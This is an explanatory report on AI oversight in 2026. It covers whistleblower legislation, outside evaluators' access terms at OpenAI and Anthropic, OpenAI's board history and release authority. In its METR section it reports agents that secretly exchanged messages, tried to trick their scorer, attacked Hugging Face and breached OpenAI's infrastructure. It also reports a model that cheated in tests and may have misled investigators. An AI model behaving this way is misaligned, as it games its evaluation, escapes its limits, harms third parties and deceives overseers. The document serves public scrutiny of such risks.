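The US has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies, and most existing protections cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider this much broader than SB 53. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. Her legal position today would be unclear, but the bill would protect her even if she had not predicted 50 deaths.

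According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), the bill would let an employee take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company fired her for it, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill covers former employees and independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors.

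Senator Chuck Grassley has argued that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage employees from talking to the government, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill has passed every year for half a century, but in July the Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debate, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats objected to the level of spending and to military action involving Iran. Congressional leaders were close to releasing a compromise text in early December,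 Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but it was unclear whether the text would include the whistleblower amendment.

### Proposals to override state law

Congress could also weaken California's existing protection. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections but would have overridden many state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thought its sweeping override made it harmful overall as written. Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft, and its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, this bill would have replaced the safety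 laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. By the end of November, Trahan was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress in autumn 2026, and Politico obtained a copy in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises the provisions. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The bill would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The federal government could block a model only by persuading a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic danger, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

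Critics thought Anthropic was offering too little in exchange for overriding state law. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. Charlie Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

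Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft was an early version for discussion and that the company would revise the override. thezvi reproduces much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft left states free to pass whistleblower laws and favoured those laws where the wording was ambiguous. He also pointed out that a court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which thezvi accepted was a big improvement. Cimino added that developers would have to report when a model broke containment and reached outside systems. The Hugging Face attack would fit that description much more clearly than it fits SB 53's definition of an incident.

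Cimino's assurance about whistleblower laws is only partly reassuring, because many of the violations an employee may report under SB 53 are violations of the law's own transparency rules. If Congress overrode those rules, a covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger, but the engineer outside the safety team could no longer rely on the company's breach of its state-mandated framework. She might still be protected under California's general law, which also covers reports of federal violations, depending on whether the new federal rules required the company to keep the promises in its framework and whether her one log was enough to show that it had broken them.

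## What outside evaluators may see at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR is the nonprofit that Tomek Korbak dealt with at OpenAI before his firing. No law gives it a right to enter an AI developer, so it sees only what a company agrees to show it, and the company can ask for control over the published report in return. Between February and October 2026, METR worked under at least five sets of terms, which the table compares. Redwood Research staff joined METR on two of the projects. A dash marks a detail missing from METR's public summaries.

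| | Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI, June | Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI, July–August | Test of agent monitoring, OpenAI, October | Embedded team, Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR |
| Time | One month | – | Six days on site | Three weeks | Continuing |
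| Systems and logs opened | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, answers about internal use | The model with and without safeguards, raw chains of thought | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 70,000 messages | The internal monitoring system | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use |
| Staff interviews | – | – | Nine researchers | – | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR |
| Withheld from METR | – | Deep access to internal systems | The main model, later events, direct access to company data | – | Customer data, legally privileged material, architecture |
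| Power to block or redact | Companies could redact or leave silently, but not veto the report | OpenAI had to approve the report | OpenAI could redact non-public information | – | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, but not veto findings |
| Payment | No fee | No fee | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | No fee | No fee |

The last row relies partly on METR's general policy. METR says on its website that it takes no compensation for this work, although companies have given it access and free tokens, the units of text that developers use to charge for a model.

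### The silent exit and the approval clause

The February–March pilot examined the AI agents that the four companies used internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read that model's chain of thought, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which non-public facts METR could repeat, and METR wrote a public report that none of them had a right to approve.

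A company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the release of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have kept itself out of the public one. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any others joined and left.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought what was missing was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting one. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledged that it did this because its work depends on good relations with them. Even so, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the chapter it reviewed, from Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support its conclusion.

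For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's main conclusion may have depended on such information. The model cheated so often in METR's tests that METR did not trust its own measurement, so METR judged the model's abilities partly from scores that OpenAI had shared. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

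METR reached the model through an API, which also limited what it could find out. METR wrote that it would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether a later model that misbehaved less in tests was better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. A month later, after its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI let METR's staff into its offices.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test in which many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to trick the program that would score them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

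Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood arrived on 29 July for a visit meant to last two days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could see.

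On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. A sample chosen this way will probably include agents that joined the attack but may miss agents that read the messages and did something else, so the attack can look more popular among the agents than it was. The investigators told OpenAI that their data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had searched for every agent that used the main message board during the attack.

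METR could partly check whether this collection of transcripts was complete, because it also had a copy of the message board. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But METR could not search OpenAI's servers itself and had to ask for any further data. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

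The three investigators could not have read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI helped by raising the limit on their use of the model tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. But about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also been running Sol. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited this reliance on AI when it called the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.

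### What METR could not investigate

OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, which is probably why Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been happening since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

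The agreement listed seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed in a blog post the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, since impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, but the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the test. METR did not get to ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation.

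The question of a wider pattern has since become more important. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, and an inquiry into the wider pattern might have provided some independent evidence about it.

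METR also could not question what OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", which was behind about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, METR could have given the model the same test with only solvable tasks and seen whether the agents still cheated. Instead, it could only read about what had already happened. OpenAI had a good safety reason to lock up a model that had just helped to attack another company, but its staff could have run a few experiments for METR on an isolated computer without handing over a copy. Even that would have carried some risk while OpenAI was still working out how the agents had got loose.

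### Whether the August report was independent

Under the agreement, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in general language, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning word for word more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations on intellectual-property grounds, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

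METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the removals the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement lets an evaluator warn readers that something is missing without revealing the secret. Readers still can't tell from it how much material the evaluator left out as unimportant.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. These changes are harder to judge than the redactions. A company can explain why a trade secret needs protection, but a request for different emphasis may have more to do with its reputation. METR admitted that the risk of discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how it drafted and redacted the report.

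Some readers argued online that nobody should call a report independent if the company it examines can redact it and decline to invite the investigators back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point about evaluators in general, telling Reuters that they know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

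METR said in the report that it stood by its conclusions despite these pressures. It praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI told Reuters in October that it did not seek to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said it normally removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

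The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and METR got a much better set of transcripts by complaining about the first, so the company did not simply dictate the result. But OpenAI controlled the period, and the investigators depended on its goodwill for return visits. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, has legal powers to obtain evidence and doesn't need an airline's permission to open an inquiry. METR's answers to its seven questions deserve a fair amount of trust, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI agreed to the right questions.

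In the autumn, OpenAI gave outsiders more time, letting one METR employee and one Redwood employee spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in its internal system for detecting misbehaving agents. METR published the results on 22 October and said the two had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR staff member had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year. These exercises covered much less of each company than a general inquiry would, but they let METR test a safeguard directly instead of relying on the company's description of it.

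### Anthropic's three tiers of access

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

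The companies also worried that evaluators might take secrets to a competitor. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That might stop an evaluator from copying a document, but it would make it hard for an employee to tell the evaluator something her managers would dislike. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

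Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The company was developing three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may make redactions, which they can challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, where evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

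Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessors. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This makes METR much easier to approach for an Anthropic employee worried about a model, because she doesn't have to guess whether the company allows the conversation, as OpenAI's employees might have to after the firings.

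Reuters described the excluded categories in two ways. CNA's later version of the story says customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, gives similar categories as grounds for redacting METR's reports. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* suggests that both restrictions applied. The difference matters especially for architecture, because an evaluator who has seen a secret design but may not publish it can at least say whether it affected her conclusions.

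Excluding customer data probably does less damage, because METR can learn how a model behaves from tests and from Anthropic's internal use of it. But it would hinder an inquiry into an incident that began in a customer's account. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, METR and two university groups analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool designed to protect users' privacy. A similar tool might partly help by showing METR how often a problem occurs, even if METR couldn't read the conversation where the problem was most serious.

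Anthropic could stretch the exclusion of legally privileged material more easily. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often direct its internal investigation, and their confidential advice and much of the analysis they commission may be privileged. Privilege doesn't generally cover the underlying facts, so METR should still be able to see the original logs, but it might not see a memo in which staff told the lawyers what had gone wrong.

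METR's right to contest redactions gives Anthropic a reason to use them sparingly. Suppose METR finds that a safety monitor misses dangerous behaviour because of an unusual feature of the model's design, and Anthropic removes the explanation. METR can still report that the monitor fails, say that Anthropic removed the explanation as architectural information, and argue that readers needed it. But METR can't reveal the feature, and no outside party decides who is right, so readers have to choose whom to believe. Still, a company that kept removing important findings would probably have to explain itself to journalists and lawmakers.

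METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October and one on 5 November. It describes both as external reviews, and the first appeared five days after the announcement, so neither is a good test of what a team could find after months inside the company.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison works well for daily access, because a resident examiner can read documents that nobody prepared for an outsider, notice when a practice changes and return to the same manager a month later. METR's staff had little chance to do any of this in their six days at OpenAI.

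METR has less power over Anthropic than US bank examiners have over banks. Examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. A bank can influence which agency inspects it by choosing between a national and a state charter, but it can't refuse an inspection or decide when it ends, and regulators can order it to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR, which can't order it to do anything. The choice of evaluator also matters. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed incidents at OpenAI.

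METR can publish more of its findings than bank examiners can, since regulators normally keep examination results confidential. But a regulator can fix a problem without telling the public, while METR has to rely mostly on persuasion and publicity, so redactions weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank regulator.

Six people may seem far too few to watch a company whose agents work around the clock, and they have to leave many more places unwatched than a larger team would. But a larger team can still look in the wrong place. JPMorgan Chase, America's largest bank, had more than 100 federal examiners on site in 2012, when traders in one of its offices lost about $6 billion. The New York Times reported that none of the examiners worked in that office.

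More readers would not help much with agents' logs. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens. A two-million-token transcript is about 1.5 million words, which would take one person around 100 hours to read. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, six people working full time would need about ten years to read them, and sixty people would need about one. A team of any realistic size will have to read samples and use AI for the rest, preferably a model from a different developer than the one under investigation.

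The objection is stronger for work that AI can't easily do, such as interviewing staff, following up a complaint or checking that a team carried out the tests it promised. Six people also can't be experts in every danger. Anthropic is addressing this partly by bringing in specialists such as SecureBio, but SecureBio can't publish without approval. It would be better to give a second organisation METR's level of access, which would also make the company less dependent on a single evaluator's judgement.

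### OpenAI's terms in November

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, it chose Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under September's White House accord. It said evaluators would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment required.

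METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can sample versions of the model saved during training, along with records of its behaviour and of what the monitors flagged. It can decide what to investigate within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

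According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. As written, these terms are close to METR's right to contest redactions at Anthropic.

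OpenAI keeps much tighter control over conversations with staff. It approves in advance which employees the Apollo team may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. According to thezvi, Apollo may publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

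An engineer might tell Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this if it finds a log that proves it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI, whose managers may be able to work out who talked. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' misunderstandings. But it helps least when an employee knows something that nobody wrote down, which is when her account would be most valuable.

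Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, so they have one less way to find problems that the approved staff don't mention. thezvi also noted that none of the planned assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to examine how well the company's own tests detect deception and other misbehaviour. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work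 in early 2027, in which Transluce would get access to more models and to information on how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions.

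## What OpenAI's board was told

Directors can question a company's managers directly, whereas METR and Apollo must first negotiate access. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within five days he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats. Two of the three were Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They have since argued that the board had full legal authority over OpenAI but too little information to use it well.

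Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit. A federal court in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026, and most of the people involved in Altman's firing testified under oath. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was honest with the board.

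### ChatGPT, the startup fund and the safety reviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But McCauley gave a similar account, and OpenAI does not appear to have claimed publicly that the board had advance notice.

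Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's return, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who joined the board with him, replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a decent reason to think that managers did not see the launch as momentous, but it doesn't show that they told the board. The omission matters more if Altman routinely told directors about smaller products, since his silence about this one would then be odd, than if they met only to discuss strategy and money.

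Toner's second complaint, which she made in a 2024 podcast, was that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said he had kept describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that a director first heard of a problem with the fund by overhearing a conversation at a dinner party. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name temporarily, to set it up quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. It moved the fund out of his name in 2024.

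The two sides therefore agree that Altman owned the fund but not on whether that mattered. An owner who takes no profit can still influence which companies get money, and the directors could not judge the risk of an arrangement they did not know about. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that directors worried more generally about Altman's failure to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Zilis mentioned a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. She said the idea came "out of left field" because Helion did not yet have a product.

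In the most serious complaint, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Hagey describes two incidents involving a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting, at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

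Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony supports the claim that Altman was unreliable about a safety process, but it concerns what he told a colleague rather than the directors. She also described her concerns as "completely management related".

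Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was a paid expert for Musk and assumed Molo could prove the allegations, so his opinion is useful as a standard for boards but isn't evidence that the allegations are true.

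Altman disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his dismissal, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. The firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not a full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It did not think the decision arose from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements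 to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.

Taylor and Summers relied on these findings when they rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

The review contradicts the former directors less than this reply suggests. Toner complained that she and her colleagues could no longer believe what Altman told them, and "breakdown of trust" is a fair description of that. A director can stop trusting the chief executive's account of safety reviews without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. The summary also did not address whether Altman's specific statements about the fund or the GPT-4 approvals were accurate, which is what outsiders would most need to know. Zilis testified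 that nothing troubled her more than what she saw as the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Taylor and Summers' experience is good evidence of how Altman treated directors after one board had fired him, but little evidence of how he treated them in 2022.

The main remaining disputes are whether Altman intended to mislead anyone and whether the omissions were serious enough to justify firing him. There is more agreement that the directors handled the firing badly. Murati, whose complaints helped prompt it, testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

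### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

Altman testified that OpenAI's founders did not think advanced AI should be "under the control of any one person". The nonprofit's board was supposed to prevent that, and it had unusual power to do so because no shareholders could vote its directors out. But directors work part-time and learn about a company mostly from papers and presentations that its managers prepare. McCauley said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

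A director who doubts the chief executive's statement that a safety body approved three features can settle the question by requesting the safety body's own records, as Toner did, but not by asking him again. Toner could request the records only because she already knew about the features. Directors could not request safety reviews of products they had never heard of, so they learned about other problems from Twitter, at a dinner party and in a corridor.

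In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told Toner that he had serious concerns about Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He wrote them a memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that the memo was 52 pages long and that, by some accounts, much of the material came from Murati. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had not checked some of her allegations with the people they concerned. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

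The board had therefore gone from depending on Altman to depending on two senior executives who were unhappy with him. The obvious way to test the memo was to interview other employees, but Altman would probably have found out within hours. WilmerHale criticised the board for not holding a full inquiry, and this risk partly excuses it. Without an inquiry, the directors also had little evidence they could show anyone when they had to defend their decision.

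Four directors, including Sutskever, signed the dismissal on 16 November and made Murati interim chief executive. Over the next few days, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Murati was the first to sign it. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with directors had helped bring about the firing. Sutskever also signed the letter, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

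The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but their knowledge and evidence were far more limited. With regular access to test results and review records, they might have noticed a missing approval and delayed that one release until someone supplied it. Altman could have answered a specific question about a document, and staff would have had much less reason to threaten to resign. Instead, the directors accumulated doubts over several years and then dismissed him, which was the most drastic step they could take.

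### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

In May 2024 the new board created a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including Altman (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive initially helped to oversee his own safety decisions. That September OpenAI made the committee independent. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the foundation's board and could halt releases.

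A separate body, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. It assesses how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy since April 2025, the group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone he designates, who also appoints the group's members. The table shows how these roles relate.

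| | Where its information comes from | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Their own tests and monitoring | They can report that a model fails a safety review |
| Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff and other internal experts | No, it recommends |
| Chief executive or delegate | The advisory group and other managers | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Regular reports, and contact with safety and security teams | Yes, even if management wants to go ahead |
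| Full foundation board | The committee and periodic briefings | Yes, and it can replace the operating company's directors |

The committee's contact with staff is the biggest improvement on 2023. OpenAI promised it "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, so a director who doubts a manager's summary can ask the people who ran the tests. But if managers choose which representatives attend and what they present, the committee may hear much the same account from staff as from managers. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release, and the committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1.

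In July 2026, OpenAI put the whole safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wanted safety engineers to have a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. That could help them fix problems before the pressure of a release date. But the manager who presents the safety team's findings is now also responsible for research progress, and may have mixed feelings about a finding that would delay it.

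By August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and "overseen" by the board's committee. The word "may" leaves unclear whether the group reviews every decision or only those that managers send to it.

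In September, OpenAI showed that it can stop a release when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain's statement did not attribute the decision to the advisory group or the board's committee. If management made that decision voluntarily, nobody has yet seen what happens when the committee wants to stop a model that the chief executive wants to release.

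### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Brockman signed for OpenAI. The accord commits companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

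1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
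4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that the company fixes the problems found.

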